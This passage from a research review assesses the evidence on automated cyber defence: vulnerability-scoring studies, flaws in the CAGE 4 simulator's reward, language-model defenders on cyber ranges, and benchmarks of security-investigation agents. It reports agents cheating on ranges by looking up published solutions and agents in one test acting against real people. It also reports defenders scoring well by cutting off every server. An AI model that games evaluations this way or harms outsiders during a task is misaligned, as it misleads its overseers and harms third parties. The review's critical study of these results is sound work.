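In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that recommends how urgently to act) and the Exploitability Index (which relies on a neural network). Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems, even though ties made some of those lists much longer than 100.

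Some disagreement is reasonable, since severity, likelihood and urgency are different things. The same researchers' second finding is stronger evidence against EPSS. Of the 1,226 flaws then in KEV, only 19.9% had ever reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before they were listed, and another 22.4% had no score before then. They conclude that EPSS underperforms as a predictor.

That conclusion is too strong. A cut-off of 0.5 is very high for a rare event. If EPSS gave 10,000 flaws a 1% chance each and attackers exploited 100 of them, the forecasts would be accurate even though every exploited flaw had a low score. The scores also date from 2021 to 2024, so they came from older versions of EPSS. The finding still shows that a team that waits for a score of 0.5 will miss most of the flaws that end up in KEV. EPSS is more useful for deciding what to repair first than what is safe to ignore.

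Most of the CVSS scores in the Milan study came from organisations other than the US National Vulnerability Database, such as software makers. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored those scores, the number of entries that CVSS caught fell from five to one in the 2025 group and from four to none in the 2026 group.

In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared scores for flaws in industrial equipment, using a network they reconstructed from reports of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. SSVC put 621 of 659 records in its least urgent category. EPSS, which they extended to a one-year forecast, ranked flaws much as IronMiner did, with a correlation of 0.77. IronMiner is a commercial score from Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six researchers. The researchers compared the scores only with each other, not with later attacks, so the agreement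 between EPSS and IronMiner doesn't show that either score is accurate.

### Tests that let in later information

A forecast test is fair only if the model is given no information that came to light after the forecast date. Such information is easy to include by mistake, because once attackers start using a flaw, researchers write about it, publish code and issue advisories. A model given those pages can "predict" an attack that has already happened.

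*Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how much later information inflates a model's recall by testing the model in two ways. The careless test split flaws at random between training and testing, and let the model read documents of any date. The strict test used earlier years for training and later years for testing, and removed every document that appeared after the decision date. Recall in the top 50 was 0.044 in the careless test and 0.005 in the strict one, an inflation factor of 8.5. When the task was to identify flaws with high EPSS scores, the factor was 5.

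The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report a recall of 0.026 for the main method under strict conditions, and they don't explain why the comparison uses 0.005. The inflation would be less than twofold if the comparison used 0.026. Their data also contained an unusually high share of exploited flaws, so none of the recall figures is an estimate of performance in practice.

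Jacobs and colleagues avoided the problem by training version 3 on data up to 31 October 2022 and testing its forecasts from 1 December. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided it by using archived scores. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) also handles dates carefully, and its results look very strong. It presents a new model that ranks flaws every week by combining EPSS with other public evidence. Of 92 flaws that entered KEV, 90 had already appeared in the model's weekly top 50, compared with 25 for EPSS alone.

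However, the weekly lists were much shorter than in real use. The researchers kept every flaw that would soon enter KEV but only 50 others for each one, so a typical list had 510 flaws. A flaw that ranked below 10 of the 500 others would rank below about 6,000 in a full pool of 300,000, far outside the top 50. ThreatLens also had an advantage in a test based on KEV because it learned from KEV listings, while EPSS learned from sensor data. In a broader test on 1,264 older KEV entries, the three versions of ThreatLens placed between 56% and 61% of the entries in the top 50, while EPSS placed 30%. The results suggest that EPSS does not fully use some helpful public evidence, but they do not show that a team could safely look at only 50 flaws a week.

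One of the researchers' examples supports CERT/CC's complaint about connected devices. Six weeks before a flaw in a network video recorder entered KEV, ThreatLens ranked it in its top 10 and EPSS ranked it 152nd. Attackers used the flaw to add recorders to a network of hijacked devices.

### Who will be attacked, and how soon

A high EPSS score means that someone will probably try to exploit a flaw, but it doesn't identify which organisations they will target. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, a security vendor's summary of a 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, reports that fewer than 5% of exploits reach more than one organisation in ten. If a flaw has a score of 0.9 and attackers who exploit it would try it against one organisation in ten, the average organisation has about a 9% chance of seeing an attempt and a lower chance of a break-in.

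The same limit applies when a team combines scores. Jacobs and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of a server's flaws. If the flaws are independent, that is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

For ten flaws with a score of 0.05 each, the result is 40%. This is the chance that sensors will record an attempt against at least one of those flaws anywhere in their networks, not the chance of an attack on that server.

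None of these studies tests a forecast of which organisation, machine or account attackers will choose, or on what day. Their results therefore don't support products that restrict an account because software predicts an attack on it. A fair test of such a product would need dated forecasts, a count of the targets that attackers left alone, and a way to tell whether the restriction prevented an attack or none was coming. EPSS mostly avoids the last problem because its forecasts don't block anything by themselves, and sensors still record attempts to exploit a flaw that many organisations have already fixed.

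There is better evidence on how much warning a forecast gives. In the main ThreatLens test, the flaws that EPSS placed in the top 50 first appeared there a median of 24 days before they entered KEV. Because attacks come before listing, the warning before the first attack was shorter, and in some cases there may have been none. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that officials update KEV by hand, usually on US working days, which can delay an entry by two or three days over a weekend. Many teams would struggle to make repairs even with 24 days' warning, given that the median company in research cited by Jacobs and colleagues repaired only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

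A forecast made after a flaw is published often comes too late. In the Milan study, 132 flaws from the 2025 group entered KEV within about seven months of publication. Seventy of them entered in the first week, and 92 had entered by day 30, when the main test began. Many probably became public because attackers were already using them. Better ranking cannot help much with those, so defenders have to rely on detecting and containing the intrusion.

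AI could shorten the warning further by helping attackers write exploits sooner, but the available figures mostly concern how fast people find flaws. Epoch AI (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious bugs by 22 May 2026. SecurityBrief reports that Mozilla's disclosures rose 164% in the first quarter, which was attributed to AI-assisted testing of the Firefox engine. Neither figure measures the time between a flaw's publication and the first attack. The Milan data are weak evidence that this time is getting shorter. In the early 2026 group, 27 of 44 KEV entries (61%) came within a week of publication, compared with 53% in 2025, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

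Faster exploit writing could also weaken the forecasts. EPSS depends heavily on published exploit code, and an attacker who can privately write a working exploit in an afternoon doesn't need to wait for someone to publish one. Jacobs and colleagues also suggested that attackers might plant misleading signals on sites such as GitHub, or switch to flaws with low scores because defenders neglect them. In 2023, they knew of no cases of either.

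The growing number of flaws is a more certain problem. If five times as many flaws appear each month and a team can only examine the same number as before, the share it examines falls from 5% to 1%. In the 2025 group, shortening the EPSS list from 5% to 1% of flaws would have cut the number of later KEV entries on it from 16 to eight.

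## Simulators, cyber ranges and competitions

A response action changes what an intruder does next, so records from a live network rarely show what would have happened without that action. On an artificial network, researchers can run the same attack with and without a defender and compare the damage.

### How CAGE Challenge 4 works

CybORG is a simulator that reduces a computer network to a list of machines, the connections between them and the access an intruder has to each machine. The CAGE challenges are public competitions that use it. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the fourth challenge, the standard benchmark for teams of defenders trained by reinforcement learning. Its simulated organisation has a headquarters, two deployed sites and a contractor, and five agents jointly defend it. Each episode lasts 500 steps, during which simulated users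 try to do their jobs.

The attacker follows a script that picks each move at random, with probabilities that depend on its progress against a machine. It may know only that the machine exists, or it may have scanned it, gained an ordinary user's access or taken full control. For example, when the standard attacker controls a machine but has not yet explored the network around it, it explores half the time and otherwise disrupts the machine's work or services.

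The defenders can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove the intruder's processes, control traffic or restore a machine from a clean image. Restoring a machine occupies an agent for five steps, removing processes for three, and analysing a machine or setting up a decoy for two.

The reward consists of penalties for work users lose, services they cannot reach and disruptive actions the attacker completes, so scores are negative and better defenders score closer to zero. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. The penalties for lost work and unreachable services also discourage needless responses, so they correspond to $C$, the cost of a wrong action in the cost rule. The challenge's designers set the size of these penalties.

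### Where the points come from

Rice and colleagues tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders whose developers have released code and trained models. They closely reproduced the published scores of both, then ran each defender through the same 100 scenarios.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| Score on the 100 shared scenarios | −187.32 | −136.43 |
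| Restore orders per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss due to the charge for those orders | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score against a changed attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. On the shared scenarios, H-MARL beat KEEP by 50.89 points, 40.3 of which came from ordering fewer restorations.

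The simulator also deducts the same one point for restoring any machine. A comment in the code describes this as a flat penalty for downtime, but rebuilding a clerk's laptop and rebuilding a payroll server cost a real company very different amounts. Users' lost work adds some difference between machines, but a policy trained this way learns to weigh mistakes by the simulator's penalties rather than a real company's losses. By its developers' own criterion, only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were correct. That rate may be tolerable when each restoration loses one point, but it would be alarming on a live network, where a restoration can destroy recent work.

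The simulator also deducts points for some orders that never run. If an agent is still busy with one action, the simulator silently discards any new order, but it still deducts the point if that order was to restore a machine. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL another 145.98. H-MARL's loss more than doubled even though its agents carried out exactly the same actions as before and nothing changed on the simulated network.

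### Luck, retraining and a different attacker

KEEP and H-MARL both choose their actions partly at random. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the scenarios, but not the ones that determine the defender's choices. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP through the same scenarios four times. Its scores had a standard deviation of 59.39 points within a scenario and 21.03 points between scenarios. The share of the variance due to the policy's own random choices is therefore

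$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

with an uncertainty range from 71.6% to 99.8%. The two sources together give a standard deviation of about 63 points per episode, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3. The top two entries on the leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the ranking between them could easily be luck. The gap between KEEP and H-MARL is too large to explain that way.

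KEEP's average scores also don't show how much its results varied between runs. In the most variable scenario, its score had a standard deviation of 335 points, compared with 36.5 in the median scenario. An organisation that gave such a policy control of its machines would have to consider the worst runs as well as the average, since the same intrusion could lead to a mild response one time and a very damaging one the next.

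Scores also vary when the same defender is retrained. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and trained the defender from scratch three times. The resulting policies scored between about −317 and −190. A company would need to retrain the defender for its own network, and one good result doesn't show that the same method will produce another.

The changed attacker in the table uses the same moves as the standard one, but it takes full control of machines faster, spends more of its time on disruption and returns more often to machines it already controls. Both defenders lost about six times as much against it. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because a more destructive attacker would hurt any defender. But much of it was preventable with better information, since adding a simple rule with accurate data on which machines were compromised recovered 67% of the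 extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL. The researchers designed this attacker by hand, without searching for the defenders' weaknesses, so a determined opponent could probably cause more damage.

The rule stood in for a human supervisor. At first, the researchers sent its orders immediately, even when an agent was busy, and only 60.5% of the orders ran on KEEP and 35.8% on H-MARL. The rule then recovered 49% of the extra loss for KEEP and 14% for H-MARL, which made H-MARL look much harder to supervise. Most of that difference disappeared when the rule waited for agents to become idle. These results show that a supervisor needs confirmation that an order ran. They don't estimate the value of human oversight, because the rule knew the true state of every machine, which no analyst does.

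The audit covers only CAGE 4, and other simulators may not share its faults. Still, Rice and colleagues know of no organisation whose live response policy comes from reinforcement learning. The automatic responses already in use come from playbooks. The best evidence for learned defenders therefore comes from simulators, and a large part of the score on CAGE 4, the most prominent benchmark, reflects an obscure penalty and chance.

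### Language-model agents on running machines

Language-model agents can defend a network without practising on it first, so researchers can test them on cyber ranges with real operating systems and software. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack a network while another defended it, and compared the results with attacks on the same network when it was undefended. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that customers can run on their own hardware.

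The defending agent repeatedly checked logs and network traffic. The model itself chose whether to add firewall rules, stop processes, change passwords and keys, isolate machines or set up decoys. The agent had a map of the network, administrators' credentials and access to the monitoring tools, while the attacker began with only an entry point.

Two of the networks came from an open-source range and contained flags, marker files that stand for valuable data. Each test lasted an hour. The table gives the number of flags the attacker captured and the cost of running the Opus defender.

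| Position of the defender | 6 machines: flags captured | Cost | 30 machines: flags captured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

The defenders got perfect results on the larger network by setting every machine's firewall to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The attacker could not steal anything, but customers and staff could not have used the servers either. The test counted only captured flags, so it rewarded containment without penalizing the loss of service. The $1.31 is the fee for using the model and excludes the cost of taking 30 machines offline.

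These tests also show little about whether an agent can recognise an intrusion. On the smaller network, the agent controlling all the machines finished securing them within three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag even without opposition. Most of the protection came from locking down the network in advance. The defender rarely had to decide whether suspicious activity came from an intruder or a member of staff, the decision that leads to wrongful containment.

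Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will remain difficult because better models improve attackers and defenders together. Their results for alias2-mini don't fit that argument well. The smaller model captured no flags as an attacker on the open-source range, but as a defender it lost almost exactly as many flags as Opus. This suggests closing down these networks took much less skill than attacking them.

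In two harder commercial exercises, the defender had a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when Opus did. On a company network, Opus slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. Alias2-mini detected the attacker on that network ten times faster than Opus did, but it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

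According to the published summary, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55% across the evaluated scenarios. This range excludes the defenders on single machines, against which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags. The results also give only one figure per arrangement, with no measure of spread, although the researchers note that every run plays out differently.

The researchers' employers have an interest in the results. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that runs the agents. The company benefits if its small model looks like a capable defender. Three others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the commercial exercises and benefits if customers want exercises with active opponents.

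Scores from ranges also need checking because agents sometimes cheat. In a separate test, the attacking agents captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 after finding that the agents had looked up published solutions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also disclosed that agents in one routine test had acted against real people and organisations, so isolating a range from the outside world can be as important as making it realistic.

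### The AI Cyber Challenge

Competitions have also tested whether software can repair code without human help. In 2016, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked one another's programs and patched their own on an isolated network. Teams lost points if their patches broke or slowed a program.

In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find the flaws and write patches without human help. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and successfully patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

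These totals combine seven systems, so they overstate what an organisation would get from running any one of them. The cost figure covers several kinds of task, so it is not the price of a patch. The organisers had planted most of the flaws and therefore knew what to look for when they judged a repair. A company that receives a patch for a newly discovered flaw would have to judge it without that knowledge.

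The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of capability, because Mythos Preview alone has found thousands of serious bugs. The competition's software, which the teams released as open source, may be a more lasting contribution. DARPA also offered $1.4 million in further prizes for integrating the technology into critical infrastructure software. The original systems depended on the competition's cloud services, so Team Atlanta, which won the final, later built OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on ordinary computers. The team has used it to find previously unknown bugs in open-source projects.

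### What passing the tests proves

Suppose a payroll program crashes when it reads a file containing a very long employee name. A repair system writes a patch, and automated checks then apply it to a copy of the program. The usual checks are:

1. Build the program, to confirm that the new code compiles.
2. Run the input that caused the crash, to confirm that the crash no longer happens.
3. Run the project's existing tests, to look for damage to other functions.
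4. Generate many more inputs automatically, to look for other ways of reaching the same flaw and for new crashes.

A patch that rejected every name longer than 20 characters could pass all four. The long name would no longer crash the program, and the project's tests would pass if they used only short names. But an employee with a 24-character name would not be paid, and the tests would miss this because nobody had written down that the program must accept such names.

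More testing reduces this risk slowly. If a patch mishandles a share $f$ of ordinary requests, and the tests are a random sample of such requests, the chance that it passes all $n$ tests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A patch that mishandles 3 requests in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests drawn at random from real requests. On a service that handles a million requests a day, it would cause about 3,000 failures daily. A patch that mishandles 1 in 100,000 would pass about 99% of the time and still cause about ten failures a day. Developers usually write tests for the situations they have thought of instead of sampling real requests, so unusual customers, old equipment and links to other companies' software often go untested.

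The checks can also miss an incomplete repair. A patch may block the input that revealed the flaw but leave another route to it, which the fourth check finds only if it happens to generate a suitable input. Even a complete patch does not remove an intruder who entered before it was installed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one AI model saved time and money by using the progress another model had made on the same target. RAND warns that agents may be able to exploit systems quickly and cheaply where staff have left a flaw partly patched or an incident partly resolved.

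Software therefore needs more authority to deploy a patch than to write one. A patch submitted for review changes nothing on a live system, and a reviewer can easily reject it. When software installs the patch on a production server, it is taking a response action, and tests reveal only some of the side effects. Installing the patch on a few machines first, with a quick way to restore the old version, limits the harm from a bad patch but leaves the other machines exposed for longer, so the right pace depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw.

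### What defenders now face

The attacks these systems must withstand have improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI, which built the exercise, reported that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

By December, AISI had results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months preparing the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the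 design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a similar company would be. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI noted that its ranges before Zero Energy also lacked penalties for setting off alerts, so attackers had no need to avoid detection. RAND recommends that future evaluations include active defenders, because ranges without them may soon be too easy to distinguish between models.

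Other tests suggest that real systems are still harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports the model's results against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. These results don't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but like AISI's, they show newer models improving.

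Zero Energy does not by itself support removing human approval. The median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, and a ten-minute wait for an analyst is about 1% of that. If a company detected the intruder early, a person would probably have time to approve the response. But the median covers the whole attack, so it doesn't show how soon the model spread beyond the first machine (the breakout time) or whether a working security team would have noticed.

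The cost may matter more than the speed, because at $168 per success an attacker could afford to try many companies, and more frequent attacks would raise the base rate. In the earlier example of the 1,000-computer firm, about 9% of alarms were real. If attacks became ten times as common and the detector stayed equally accurate, about half would be real. Automatic isolation would then be right much more often, although each wrongful isolation would do the same harm. Martin reported no such rise in attacks as of September 2026, so this is still hypothetical.

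The safeguards that AISI switched off protect the public only while the companies running the models keep them on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for the skills tested in Zero Energy, attackers could have a comparable model by around mid-2027. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

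## Benchmarks of agents that investigate and plan a response

Most of an autonomous security agent's work comes before any response action, and benchmarks measure how well it does that work. The headline results from 2026 range from 3.8% to 97.1%, largely because the tasks differ widely.

### Five tests of investigation

In the hardest of these tasks, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents only a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no questions or hints, and told them to find the exact times of the malicious events. Kumar runs Simbian, a company that sells security agents.

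Two other tests begin with an alert. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies with at least 600,000 log events each and inserts 74 kinds of attack. The agent receives a short alert, such as a warning about an email to a named employee, then searches the logs and writes a report. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) turns 129 patterns from real incidents into 794 cases in cloud accounts. The alert is false in 319 of these cases, and the agent has to decide which alerts are real.

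*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on disk copies taken from ten machines after the researchers attacked them. The agent gets a copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and must report what happened and write a repair plan.

The most guided test is Boss of the SOC (BOTS v1), a public competition from the log-software company Splunk. Its 31 scored questions lead contestants through two intrusions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) uses it to measure what agents achieve for a given amount of money.

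| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Grading | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw Windows logs | Times of malicious events | Automatic, against labels from detection rules | Best of five models flagged 3.8% of malicious events | Chona and colleagues, Simbian (vendor) |
| LEGION | A short alert and search tools | A report with findings and attack indicators | A language model for findings, text matching for indicators | Findings recall 0.91–0.96, indicator precision 0.61–0.72 | Amouyal and colleagues, Legion Security (vendor) |
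| SIR-Bench | An alert and cloud logs | A verdict with evidence | Engineers' labels for verdicts, text matching for findings | 97.1% of attacks confirmed, 73.4% of false alarms rejected | Begimher and colleagues, Amazon Web Services |
| SecRespond | A disk copy, alerts and scan results | Four reports, including a repair plan | Three language models with experts' checklists | Best of 23 models averaged 72.4% | Wang and colleagues, Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
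| BOTS v1 | Company logs and guided questions | Short answers | Automatic, against official answers | Best model earned 93.9% of the points | Kassianik and colleagues, using Splunk's questions |

Only SIR-Bench includes false alarms. Every case in LEGION and SecRespond contains an attack, so they can't show whether an agent would wrongly declare an incident when there was no attack. SecRespond is the only one of these benchmarks that requires a repair plan.

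### Why the scores are so far apart

In LEGION, the agents' searches returned 89% to 97% of the attack events. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8%. Much of this gap comes from scoring. LEGION counts an event as found if it appears in the agent's search results, while the Cyber Defense Benchmark counts it only if the agent submits its exact time.

An analyst may not need every timestamp the test asks for, because one intrusion can leave hundreds of records and finding twenty of them may be enough to respond. The same model's result was very different on a more lenient measure. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 46% in a later, extended version of the test, which appears to measure coverage of attack types instead of individual events.

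Even on that measure, no model passed. Chona and colleagues set the pass mark at half the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, which they consider the minimum for unsupervised work. In the original test, Opus 4.6 reached that mark in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models didn't reach it in any. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that all 11 models in the extended test also failed.

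Simbian benefits from this result because it sells software that adds its own tools and knowledge to such models. SecurityBrief quotes the company as claiming 95% accuracy at customers' sites. That figure can't be compared with a recall of 3.8%, because if 95% of a customer's alerts were false, software that dismissed every alert would also be 95% accurate.

The starting point probably matters as much as the scoring. An agent given an alert that names an employee can start its search there, while an agent with only raw logs has to work out where to look. SecRespond gives better evidence on this because its agents faced both situations on the same machines. Between 30% and 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, and the rest left only traces on the disk. Models averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious programs, files and addresses, which often caused alerts, and 58.8% for detecting persistence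 mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder return after a restart or clean-up.

An alert also helps less when an attack does not clearly depart from normal behaviour. In one LEGION scenario, an attacker diverts invoice payments through ordinary-looking emails spread over weeks, and agents made only 38% to 75% of the expected findings. They made 52% to 72% when a departing employee downloaded files with a valid account. No single event looks malicious in such cases, so the agent has to notice that someone is doing more than usual.

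Log volume and newer models are weaker explanations for the gap. LEGION's logs are several times larger than those in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, so volume can't account for it. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the harmless but suspicious activity, one agent's precision on attack indicators fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Tripling all activity reduced it to 0.65. A newer model doesn't explain much either. LEGION's main results come from GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 still found 71% to 75% of attack events in LEGION, and in SecRespond it was less than one point better at detection than Opus 4.6.

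### What the budget buys

On BOTS v1, Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once an agent has missed the important record, more searching often adds cost without improving the answer. DeepSeek made about 4,500 tool calls at the lower limit, while Claude Opus 4.8 earned the highest score with 603. Opus cost about 31 cents per attempt, not counting the log platform or an analyst's time to check the answers.

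A limit matters much more if it stops the agent before it submits anything. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) studies a test in which agents write detection rules from reports about attackers. An agent that reaches the limit of 70 messages scores zero for the whole task, even if it has already passed some stages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached the limit on 12 of 50 tasks. When the researchers allowed it more messages, it finished every task, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. Rankings under a tight limit therefore partly reflect which models finish in fewer messages.

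The high scores on BOTS v1 may also reflect memorized answers, because Splunk published the data in 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues asked the questions without giving the agents tools or logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, which suggests that they had seen the answers in training. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% without tools but 88.4% with them, so its score with tools is better evidence of investigation than Opus 4.8's 93.9%.

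Guided questions also make the work easier, although they did not always produce high scores. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), where agents answered set questions about 57 tables of logs, the best model then available earned a reward of 0.606. For 23 of the 31 questions in BOTS v1, agents received the answers to earlier questions, which an analyst investigating a real incident would not have.

### When a verdict triggers containment

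SIR-Bench is the closest of these tests to the decision that comes before containment. The agent tested confirmed 461 of 475 real attacks and wrongly confirmed 85 of 319 false alarms, so about 84% of the alerts it confirmed were real. But 60% of all alerts in the test were real, compared with about 9% in the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 computers. At the same error rates, the agent would confirm nearly all of that firm's 10 true alarms and about 27 of its 100 false ones, so about 27% of the alerts it confirmed would be real.

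That is far below the 91% calculated earlier for an agent that passed only 1% of false alarms. With the same illustrative costs, it justifies isolating a laptop without approval, but not the production server.

SIR-Bench's combined score hides this weakness. Let $D$ be the share of attacks that the agent confirms and $R$ the share of false alarms that it rejects. The published scores fit

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,D\,R}{9R + D}$$

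although the paper prints the formula with $D$ and $R$ exchanged in the denominator. The agent scores 0.94, compared with about 0.86 for human analysts. An agent that confirmed every attack but rejected only 40% of false alarms would score 0.87, still slightly better than the analysts. Begimher and colleagues justify the weighting by saying that a false alarm wastes time but causes no direct security harm. That is reasonable if an analyst reads the verdict. It is wrong if the verdict disables somebody's account.

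The comparison with human analysts is also rough, because their figures are estimates from operational records rather than results on the same 794 cases. Amazon tested only its own agent, so the results don't show how hard the cases are for other agents.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The rejection rates for the four types of attack imply an overall rate of about 69%, not the reported 73.4%. The paper also reports that the agent made at least five new discoveries in 68.4% of real attacks but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. The 97.1% detection rate does match its breakdown.

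LEGION's weak point affects response more directly. Attack indicators are the internet addresses, domains and email addresses that an agent links to the attacker, and a security team might well block all of them. With a precision of 0.61 to 0.72, three or four of every ten would be unrelated to the attack. Some could belong to suppliers or to employees working from abroad. Recall was between 0.82 and 0.88, so automatic blocking would also miss some of the attacker's indicators.

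Amouyal and colleagues tested five agent designs, including one in which a second model criticised the draft report, and none solved this problem. Legion Security concludes that autonomous use would be difficult at this level of precision, even though it sells in this market. The agents still found more than fixed sequences of searches based on experts' playbooks did.

### Why repair plans trail detection

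All 23 models in SecRespond were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. Their average score was about 68% for detection and 47% for planning. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results, with 79.0% and 65.7%, which average to the headline figure of 72.4%.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Security experts divided the ten machines' problems into 280 checkpoints. For detection, an agent earns one point for noticing a problem, one for citing evidence and one for identifying the cause. For planning, it earns one point for a correct repair and one for completeness, which includes checking that the repair worked and considering its side effects. An agent that found 68% of the problems and wrote a correct but incomplete repair for each would score about 34% for planning.

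The rest of the gap comes from real omissions. Persistence mechanisms lower both scores because an agent that misses one can't plan to remove it. Agents also tend to recommend only the first obvious steps, such as stopping a malicious program and deleting its file. They don't advise staff to change the passwords it stole, block its outgoing connections or confirm that the business's own software still works. On a machine that ran a company application in a container, almost no plan included a check that the application still worked after the clean-up.

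Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to incomplete repairs rather than wrong ones, but that doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's results. On one machine, it earned full marks for detecting a program that was secretly mining cryptocurrency. Its plan for dealing with the program averaged 0.33 points out of 2, with one point from one of the three judges and none from the other two.

The researchers gave some models a written routine from a working incident-response team, with templates for reports and repair plans but no answers. GPT-5.4's planning score on the same machine rose from 26% to 83%. Apparently the model could already write a much better plan but had not known what a good one should contain. Some of the gain may come from templates that resemble the marking scheme, but a plan that includes verification is also better in practice. With the routine, however, GLM-5.1's detection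 fell by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another, probably because it stopped looking when it reached the end of the routine.

No model fully detected and repaired the problems on any of the ten machines. This is less surprising than it sounds. With an average of 28 checkpoints per machine, an agent that handled each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, would complete a machine with probability

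$$q^{28}$$

An agent that gets 90% of checkpoints right would finish only about 5% of the machines. To finish half, it would need to get almost 98% right. Many checkpoints concern background details or general hardening, so missing one of them may do no harm, but missing the intruder's way back in is much more serious.

### What an incomplete repair leaves behind

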